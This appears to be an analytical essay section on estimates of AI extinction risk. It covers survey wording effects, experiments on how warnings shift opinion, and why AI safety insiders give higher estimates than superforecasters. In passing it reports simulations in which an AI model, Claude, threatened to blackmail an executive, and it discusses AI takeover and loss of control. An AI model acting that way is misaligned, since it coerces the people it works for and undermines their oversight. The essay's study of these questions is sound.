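The best-known figure for expert opinion, a 5% chance of human extinction, comes from surveys by Katja Grace's group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which went to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Of these, 2,778 answered. Each respondent received one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Earlier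 in the survey, they had all been asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| What researchers estimated | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
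| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |
| The outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming such machines exist | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |

These answers vary far less than those that differed by a factor of 600,000, but they are still inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so the second probability can't be higher than the first, yet its median was twice as high in both years. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between groups this large), so chance is an unlikely explanation. As with the analysts in 1982 who read about an invasion of Poland, naming a cause may have reminded some researchers of a danger they would otherwise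 have overlooked. Others may have read the question as assuming that humans had already lost control.

Adding a time limit of 100 years barely changed the answers. Either the researchers thought most of the danger would come within that time, or they paid little attention to the limit.

The question in the last row had the lowest mean, although it asked researchers to assume that such powerful machines exist. That assumption should raise the probability of catastrophe, if it has any effect. Researchers also had to give probabilities to good, neutral and mildly bad futures, so the unpacking effect may have lowered their figure for the worst one.

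Wording made more difference to dates. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that they could do every *occupation* only by 2116. Some of the gap may arise because people considered when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to consider only what was feasible. The answer also depended on the format of the question. The combined forecast put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away when researchers named the year themselves, and 34 years away when others gave probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, and they take such effects as a sign that even the group's combined answer is not a reliable guide to the truth. Estimates of p(doom) by a particular year are subject to the same uncertainty.

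In *AI Impacts Survey*, a post on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the answers were inconsistent in other ways. The median researcher gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after it could do every task better. He thought a machine built so differently from a person could hardly be only slightly better at everything. He may be right, but his objection doesn't show whether the researchers' estimates of extinction are too high or too low.

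### Critics of the surveys

Many AI researchers also disliked the questions themselves. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to being told to assume that machines would outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took the survey and regretted it because it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from effective altruist funders, and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

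The complaint about assumptions is weaker than it looks, because the questions behind the 5% headline didn't tell researchers to assume such machines, and the one that did produced the lowest mean. Van Erven's remedy of specifying a mechanism could also have raised the estimates, which he wouldn't want, since the question that came closest to giving one, about losing control of AI, produced the highest answers.

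Grace answered the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the survey raised extinction. She also checked the researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5% too, so people already worried about AI can't have produced the figure by themselves. This is good evidence against the simplest charge of bias, but weaker evidence about the 85% of invited researchers who never answered.

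She also considered whether people write 5% when they mean something tiny. She argued that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%. Many researchers gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they were also trying to write tiny numbers. Those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures, but she would expect lower ones if more thought exposed the mistake. She knows of only one study that found the huge drop when people answered in odds.

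The college graduates count against the argument about rounding, because their median for extinction from any cause was 5% before it became 1 in 15 million. The argument about reflection is stronger, though people who already fear AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it. Together, her points make it unlikely that the researchers' 5% was a mistake for something like one in millions, but they don't show whether a better way of asking would have produced 5%, 1% or 0.2%.

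Grace concedes that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead. The question also covers severe disempowerment, and some researchers wrote that they had other disasters in mind, so nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying. Many headlines in January 2024 nevertheless reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. When AlexChalk asked for newer figures in the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace replied that the results should be out soon, but they don't seem to have appeared. The published answers therefore predate the coding agents and the security scandals of 2026.

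Two groups' answers can differ because of who is in each group as well as how the question is worded. Kestin and Soares adapted the first of the three extinction questions for their audience at Harvard, whose median before the talk was ten times the researchers' figure. They had changed the wording and the answer format, but people who choose to attend a talk by the president of MIRI also aren't typical, and Kestin and Soares list this among the likely reasons for the gap.

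### When a rough number is enough

The philosopher Huw Price, who helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, has argued that a sufficiently bad outcome needs only a modest probability to demand action. A precaution is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, r is the share of that risk the precaution removes, L is the loss and C is what the precaution costs, in the same units as the loss. If L is the death of all 8 billion people now alive and the precaution removes 1% of the risk, its expected benefit is as follows:

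| Probability of extinction | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 million |
| 5% | 4 million |
| 0.38% (the superforecasters' median for AI by 2100) | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 30 million | fewer than 3 |

Two people who put p(doom) at 5% and 50% should both want the precaution unless it would sacrifice more than 4 million lives or their equivalent. Alignment research and safety tests for new models cost far less than that, so the two can stop arguing about p(doom) and do that work. Price's argument is strongest here because it doesn't depend on an exact probability.

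The gap between 5% and 50% can still matter for drastic measures. Suppose a four-year halt to AI would remove half of the risk, saving 200 million lives in expectation at 5% and 2 billion at 50%. If superintelligence would prevent every death, as the young Yudkowsky hoped, a four-year delay would mean about 220 million deaths that it could have prevented. The halt would then lose slightly more lives than it saves by the 5% estimate, but save far more than it loses by the 50% estimate.

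The argument fails even for minor precautions when the estimates range from 5% to 1 in 30 million. A precaution that does as much harm as 1,000 deaths is clearly worth taking if the risk is 5%, but not if it is 1 in 30 million. Counting future generations could change this, since with enough future people at stake even a 1 in 30 million risk is a large expected loss. But the same reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice to prevent almost any imaginable disaster, and many people reject it for that reason.

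Someone who can't decide between the two figures should average them, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. If the 5% figure has only a one in ten chance of being right, the overall risk is about 0.5%, and the precaution is again worth about 400,000 lives. So Price's argument still works for anyone who takes the 5% figure seriously. The reason to do so has to come from the arguments about AI, because the college graduates gave both kinds of answer and their survey can't show which was better.

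Karger advises checking whether a decision changes when one group's estimates replace another's, and being less confident in it if it does. He also suggested that people who disagree tenfold about the risk might still agree on policies, such as making AI companies legally liable for harm. Asking directly about policy avoids small probabilities, but wording can affect those answers too. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Some researchers may have changed their minds after the events of 2026, but the two surveys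 asked different people different questions.

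## Do people become more worried after hearing the case for doom?

People usually report more worry about an AI catastrophe just after reading or hearing a warning about one. The average rise is small in some studies and moderate in others, and some people lower their estimates of the risk.

Researchers have measured the change in two ways. In a before-and-after study, people answer some questions, take in the warning and answer again. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly choose who gets the warning and compare those people with the rest. The randomised design is more reliable, because people often change their answer when asked the same question twice, even if they have learned nothing in between. In either design, someone who has just watched a video about human extinction can guess what the researchers expect and may give a higher number to please them.

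### Five headlines

Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three rounds between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 people. Half of the people in the second round lived in Britain, and everyone else lived in the United States. Three groups read five headlines each, with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the sets would differ more in subject than in style.

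The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first round and by 0.25 in the third, or 6–7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third round, the rise was 0.31 points, which could easily be chance after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% standard, three or four would appear to succeed even if headlines had no effect.

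The "capability" measure is also hard to interpret. It asked people how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and a person can believe that AI could wipe out humanity while thinking it almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first round and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. But the rises they report for catastrophe are in perceived capability, so the experiments show little about how far five headlines would move anyone's p(doom).

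The study was mainly designed to test a common criticism of catastrophic framing, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. It found no consistent sign of this. In the first round, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points out of five. In the second round, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed the 5% standard for statistical significance after correction. In the larger third round, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, which is well within chance. The second-round fall is weak evidence of distraction because it did not recur. Whichever headlines people read, they thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

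This is good evidence about what individuals worry about, but many of the critics were thinking of institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A foundation has to divide its money between the two dangers, even though survey respondents can rate both nine out of ten. Hoes herself was cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

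### Eight pages of warnings

People who read more than headlines might change their minds more. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans with no training in computer science seven or eight pages of warnings. The pages came from Hendrycks and colleagues' overview of catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. The study kept only people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly, so these participants had read the text.

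After reading the text, people's average view of AI's effect on society was 0.40 points worse on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing was 0.32 points lower. The Bayes factors for these changes were 147,324 and about 37. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the text changed people's views than if it didn't, so even a very large one can accompany a modest change, such as the 0.40 points here, which is a tenth of the scale's length.

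On whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject closest to p(doom), the Bayes factor was 0.68, too close to 1 to show whether the reading changed people's views. This is probably because Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading to avoid repetition. Beforehand they asked, for instance, whether people agreed that AI can influence people's opinions, which hardly anyone would dispute. Afterwards they asked, for instance, whether humans may become unable to turn off advanced AI. People would agree less with the second set even if their opinions hadn't changed.

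The rest of the study offers a way round the problem. Chance assigned another 718 people to neutral texts about language models or recommendation systems, and they answered the same questions before and after. Their answers show roughly how much of the change comes from the questions alone. Hou and colleagues analysed the group that read the warnings by itself, but their published averages allow a comparison:

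| Average change on a five-point scale | Neutral texts | Warnings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that humans may lose control of AI | −0.55 | −0.14 | +0.41 |
| Confidence in safety testing | +0.18 | −0.32 | −0.50 |
| Belief that AI is good for society | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.50 |

Seen this way, the warnings do seem to have made people more afraid of losing control, by nearly as much as they changed the other two opinions. The gap shrinks to about 0.2 points if the comparison includes only the neutral texts about language models. One of those mentions a team at OpenAI working out how to stop a superintelligence from going rogue, so it may have worried readers a little too.

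### Videos and articles

Unlike the researchers in these two studies, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, asked people for a probability. In December 2022, it showed ten news articles and videos to 500 Americans and Dutch people, 50 for each item, and asked them before and after for the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average answer rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, according to *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023), which describes Alexia Georgiadis's report on the study. To justify that change in a single reader, an argument would need a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Most of the items made at least one point that could justify a change that large for someone who had never thought about the subject. But the study had no control group, so nobody knows how much of the rise would have happened without the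 articles and videos.

Videos raised estimates more than articles did, by 4.8 points on average. The study also asked people to name three events that could cause extinction. After the video or article, 40% of people on average put AI higher on the list than before, or added it. The Observatory found its participants on Prolific, a survey website. The forecaster Peter Wildeford commented that people who take surveys there are more educated and more left-wing than the public, and that 74% voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hou and colleagues also used Prolific, as did Hoes and Gilardi, who did balance their samples for ideology.

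In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven newer items on 350 Americans. The average estimate rose most, by 11 points, after Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for governments to shut down AI development. It rose by about 4 points after another *Time* article, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy. The Observatory suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust, but that can't explain a difference between two articles in the same magazine.

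Yudkowsky's article may well have been the more frightening one, perhaps because of his grim manner, but 50 readers are too few to tell. The two articles raised people's concern by the same amount, 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. In groups this small, a few readers can also shift the average probability a lot. If one reader out of 50 jumps from 5% to 90%, the average goes up by 1.7 percentage points, so four such readers could produce the whole gap in average probability between the articles.

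### Newcomers and experts at Harvard

A talk in person can do more than an article, since the speaker can answer objections. Soares's Harvard talk drew about 180 people, and the mean estimate of the 89 who answered both surveys rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down. Kestin and Soares found that the change depended heavily on how much people said they had known about the subject:

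| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing at all about the subject before.)

The groups had started out with similar estimates, so the talk seems to have caused the difference between them. We would expect this difference if people respond sensibly to evidence, because newcomers are hearing the arguments for the first time, while experts have already taken them into account and should keep their estimates, as eight of the ten did. We would also expect it if the talk were merely persuasive, because newcomers don't know the standard replies. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could get more from the counterarguments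 Kestin raised, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. This is a guess, since only two experts changed their answers.

Participants, including the self-described experts, reported their familiarity with the subject only after the talk. Someone shaken by the talk could easily have felt in hindsight that they had known very little before, which would exaggerate the pattern.

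People also became more confident in their answers, with the share who felt very or completely confident rising from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most among those who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as further evidence that people really had changed their beliefs. They may be right, but the link doesn't show whether the new beliefs are better. Specialists are divided on the question, so a careful newcomer could just as reasonably be less sure after an hour that includes serious counterarguments.

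The study has no control group, and its audience chose to come. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same sentence. Soares is also one of the study's two authors. The poll was anonymous, so his role isn't a reason to doubt the figures, but it would be useful for someone else to repeat the study with another speaker. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they were the least impressed, the true average rise was smaller than reported.

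### What counterarguments and music do

None of these studies shows how much of the rise comes from the arguments themselves. In 2024, AI Impacts tested individual arguments in a poll it called "small and scrappy", reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 Americans took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the largest. Each person gave a p(doom), read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a p(doom) again.

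In the first round, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling. This baffled the researchers until they considered that each argument had come with a list of counterarguments. When they removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. In the biggest round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged, for an average rise of 1.3 percentage points. In a group of 500, that is about 100 people against 75, a gap that chance alone would produce roughly one time in fifteen.

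The reversal in the first round is less likely to be chance, although the sample was only 40 people and the researchers did not randomly assign who saw the counterarguments. It does not show that the public is irrational, because estimates should fall if the objections are new to people and the danger is already familiar from films. A commenter still found the result embarrassing for humanity, and suggested adding a reply to each counterargument to test whether people weigh the objections or merely notice that some exist.

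This matters for the other studies because most of their texts gave only one side. The Harvard audience heard counterarguments and still became more worried on average, but Soares was on stage to answer those arguments.

AI Impacts presented the eleventh argument, like the others, as a reason to think advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it was a fake that argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked third from bottom at raising their p(doom), so they were not quite answering at random. But every argument's average rating fell between 2 and 3, and each had about 45 readers, so the order must be partly luck. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their p(doom) from 26% to zero.

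The argument from expert opinion, which told people that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, did worst at raising estimates. Campaigners constantly use this figure, but it failed because participants' estimates were already higher. Before reading anything, they had given an average p(doom) of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone at 24% who learns that experts say 5% has a reason to worry less. One commenter suggested instead that people say higher numbers than they believe and then drift towards whatever number they see.

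The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Button users gave lower estimates from the start. One of the researchers thought this was because the options "less than 1%" and "1–5%" showed people that a low answer was acceptable. The effect is small compared with the drop from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds, but it could still hide a rise of 1.3 points.

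The Harvard survey has a related problem. It offered seven ranges and recorded each answer as the midpoint of its range, so a person who moved from 59% to 61% would have counted as moving from 50% to 70%, while someone who moved from 61% to 79% would have counted as not moving.

### A nearer date

Warnings about AI often stress how little time is left, as *AI 2027* does with the date in its title. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer date worries people more, though they asked about jobs, not extinction. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to read one of three texts, which predicted heavy job losses from "transformative AI" by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern. Taken together, the three texts made people more worried about technological unemployment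 but did not increase their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised people's worry about job loss on its own. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that 2060 may have seemed more believable. That is possible, but a significant result for 2060 alone doesn't show that it raised worry more than the other dates did. The safer conclusion is that moving the date by 34 years made little difference. Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, when 2026 must have sounded absurd to many people. Readers who have since watched AI agents take over much of programming might react differently.

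The texts about jobs made people worry more without changing what they wanted the government to do. Campaigners who warn of extinction may have a similar difficulty. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that such warnings have not produced sustained public mobilisation.

### Content or manner?

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, an Oxford master's dissertation by Johanna, came closest to varying the tone of a warning without changing its content. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control.

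The frightening article raised people's assessment of existential risk the most and the hopeful one the least. Among those who read the frightening article, 9% gave the risk the top rating of seven, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. They were also only a third as likely as those who read nothing to give it the lowest rating. The frightening article would have had an even stronger effect if people had found it as believable as the others.

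But the articles differed in content as well as tone. The hopeful one described promising efforts to reduce the risk, which the frightening one left out. A reader who learns that capable people are working on a problem has a reason to think it less dangerous, regardless of the article's tone. There was also only one article of each kind, so any other difference between them could have affected the results. Johanna advises caution about the results because this was her first study of this kind and she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

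The main part of Hou and colleagues' experiment does keep the information fixed. The neutral texts came in two versions, one that described AI in human terms and one that didn't. For example, one said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". When Hou and colleagues combined the results for texts about language models and recommendation systems, they found evidence against any meaningful effect of the wording on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control. The result for the other measure was inconclusive.

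The style of the texts hardly mattered in this experiment, which suggests that a few pages of words like "want", "scheme" and "deceive" don't frighten people by themselves. Writers on AI risk often describe AI systems this way, and critics have said that the words alone cause fear. But the texts were calm explanations, and nobody has yet compared a warning about extinction with the same warning rewritten in flat prose. Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's substance may matter more than its style. Their packet of warnings can't confirm this, because it differed from the neutral texts in both substance and style.

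The comments on the Observatory's first study offer slight evidence in the other direction. A CNN video about Stephen Hawking's fears had done especially well, and one reader attributed this to Hawking's reputation. Jakub Kraus replied that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had not done unusually well. He added that most of the CNN video was an interview with James Barrat, who wrote *Our Final Invention* and whom Kraus considered an excellent speaker. If Kraus is right, people were responding partly to how well Barrat spoke, though the video and the article also differed in content.

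Frightening scenarios may even raise people's estimates of other dramatic events. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a pilot with 42 people from a LessWrong chat group. About half first imagined being president of the United States and having to decide whether to attack China, which was about to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI. They then gave higher probabilities than the others to all four kinds of US-China cooperation in the survey. For a robust joint pause in AI development, their average was 19%, compared with 13% for the others. The scenario may have reminded them why countries might cooperate, or imagining something so extreme may have made everything out of the ordinary easier to believe. If the second explanation is right, it could also account for part of any rise in p(doom) after a warning. The pilot was too small to distinguish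 between the two explanations, but a larger study could do so by asking about unlikely good outcomes as well as bad ones.

### How long it lasts

Each of these studies measured people's opinions within minutes of the warning, and none followed up later. Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects tended to persist. If that holds here, the Observatory's rise of 6.8 points would shrink to between 3 and 4. It might also disappear once people returned to their ordinary lives, or grow if they started to notice AI news they would previously have skipped. An hour-long experiment also can't show the effect of reading such warnings for years, as members of the rationalist community have.

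The Existential Risk Observatory has some evidence about slower changes. Before showing participants anything, it asks them to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and it counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk. About 7% of participants met that standard in December 2022, and about 12% of a different group did in April 2023. Between the two surveys, GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause came out, and there was heavy news coverage of ChatGPT, which at least 80% of the April participants had heard of. Some of them had probably read a warning, but many had also used ChatGPT and seen what it could do.

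## Why do people closest to the subject give higher estimates?

A single warning usually moves people's estimates of AI risk by a few percentage points, but estimates can differ much more between people who work on the subject and people who don't. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nine of them said 70% or more.

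The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows a fairer comparison, because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions. From June to October, 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters estimated, among other things, the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

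There seems to be no newer superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 that included superforecasters, but it gives only the experts' medians for a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. For a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the superforecasters gave a higher median probability (70%) than the experts (62%). Superforecasters evidently expect AI to do serious harm, but they disagree with the experts about the most extreme outcomes.

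| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| 29 AI experts | June–October 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 30 AI experts | June–October 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
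| 88 superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts on a newer panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The leaders' 25% and the experts' 3% are answers to different questions. The leaders' question covered every cause and included futures in which people survive without power. One leader put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks an AI takeover would lead to extinction about one time in four. On that view, a 25% risk of takeover implies about a 6% risk of extinction, so the leaders and the tournament's experts may disagree much less than their figures suggest. People outside the field also don't all give low estimates. The Americans in AI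 Impacts' poll had a median p(doom) of 11% before they read anything.

Wording can't explain the difference between 3% and 0.38%, and perhaps nothing specific to AI can either. The tournament's nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.074%, which is nearly the same ratio as for AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered disease.

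### Do they know more?

People who study a danger should know more about it than people who don't, so their higher estimates may be better informed. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested part of this idea on 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Participants rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

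About 63% of respondents had never heard of the safety term "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name, and they tended to worry less. Respondents were also asked about scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew that term fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

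The same pattern would appear even if nothing people learned had changed their minds. Reading about instrumental convergence may make someone worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about it, and those who think the subject is silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Familiarity goes with false beliefs as well as true ones. People who can name several homeopathic remedies are probably more likely than others to believe in homeopathy, just as people who can explain subduction are more likely to accept that continents move.

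The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was also fairly weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed took part, and most of the safety researchers who did came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, where Field was also working. There were at most about ten of these researchers, but they may account for a good part of the correlation because they knew the terms and strongly rejected the idea that the risks are overstated.

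Technical knowledge of AI doesn't seem to raise estimates, since the most worried people in Field's survey knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. Field also gave each person one of four short texts. Three were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. This is only slight evidence against the knowledge explanation, because five minutes of reading can't replace years of study, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

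Estimates also differ between groups with roughly equal forecasting skill. Samotsvety is a group of forecasters with an excellent record and close ties to effective altruism. In 2022, the year of the tournament, it put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. Takeover is a broader outcome than extinction, but the superforecasters gave only about 2% even for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Samotsvety's members may have known more about AI than the superforecasters did. They may also have been drawn to effective altruism because they already found its worries plausible.

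### Who joins

Selection can produce a worried community without changing a single mind. Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 already put the risk at 20% or more. They join the AI safety community at a rate of 10%, and the other 900 join at a rate of 1%. The community then has 10 members with the high view and 9 without it, so just over half of the members hold a view that only a tenth of the population holds. In odds,

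odds among members = odds in the population × (joining rate of the worried / joining rate of the rest)

(100 / 900) × (10% / 1%) = 10 / 9

This calculation has the same form as the rule for updating on evidence, with the ratio of joining rates in place of the likelihood ratio, although nobody has received any evidence. Later stages of selection multiply the odds again. If worried members are three times as likely as the others to stay, reach a senior position and go to a summit, the odds at the summit are 30 to 9, and 77% of the people there hold the high view.

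The organisers of the 2026 summit acknowledged that their sample probably leaned towards people who already thought these risks deserve special attention. People who worry mainly about AI's present harms, who often call themselves AI ethicists, would be unlikely to attend. According to titotal, the critic of *AI 2027*'s timing models, selection also affects forecasts of dates, because people who expect AGI to be far off are less likely to make a career of AI safety.

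The choice of guests could also have lowered the median. Some critics said the guests came mostly from one part of the field, close to effective altruism, and pointed to other groups such as MIRI and PauseAI. More guests from those two groups would probably have raised the median. In a survey that Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran in 2021, respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave a median probability of 70% that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median among those who named another employer was 26%. Only five people named MIRI. Nearly everyone in the survey had worked on long-term AI questions, so unfamiliarity with the subject is unlikely to explain the difference. MIRI may have hired people who shared its outlook, or its staff may have convinced one another.

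The tournament's experts and superforecasters differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Even when assuming rapid AI progress, the experts on the 2026 panel gave a lower estimate than the 2022 experts gave without that assumption. They were different people, so this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had become less worried.

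In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Ezra Karger described self-selection that would have made the gap between experts and superforecasters look too small. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, and the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend dozens of hours forecasting them. About half of the experts who started dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and nobody knows what the experts who left would have forecast.

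None of this makes the high estimates wrong. Most doctors who campaign against smoking believed it was harmful before they started, and they were right. But a newcomer who finds that nearly everyone at an AI safety conference is worried learns much less than if those people had been picked at random and become worried after studying the subject.

### Which arguments people look for

Selection also affects which arguments get developed. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with Samotsvety, argued in 2023 that a small and intelligent community had spent years producing arguments for danger from AGI, while no community had put as much effort into arguments against it. People who find the idea absurd usually move on to other work, so those best placed to develop the case against it rarely do. Their first objections, made in passing, sound weak next to replies that others have refined for a decade. Sempere's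 colleagues compared this to Christian apologetics, where far more people work full-time on defending the faith than on refuting it.

Suppose there are 20 good arguments on each side, each strong enough to multiply or divide the odds by 1.2. They cancel out, so a reader who starts at 5% and hears all 40 should stay there. But if people have looked much harder on one side and found 15 of the arguments for doom and only 3 of those against it, a reader who weighs every published argument fairly will multiply the odds by

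1.2¹⁵ / 1.2³ = 1.2¹² ≈ 8.9

and end up at 32%. The reader has made no mistake about any single argument. The mistake is to treat the published arguments as if they were a fair sample of the possible ones.

One reader replied to Sempere that both sides had been arguing for so long that few important considerations could still be missing, and that an imbalance matters much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. The reader also thought people in these communities were more willing than apologists to look for flaws in their own case. That claim has some support, since some of the best objections came from people who take the risk seriously, such as Grace and Christiano. The imbalance has probably also shrunk since 2023, as extinction became a public subject and more outsiders began to write against the case for it. Even so, most people who can make a living from thinking about AI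 catastrophe consider it a serious possibility.

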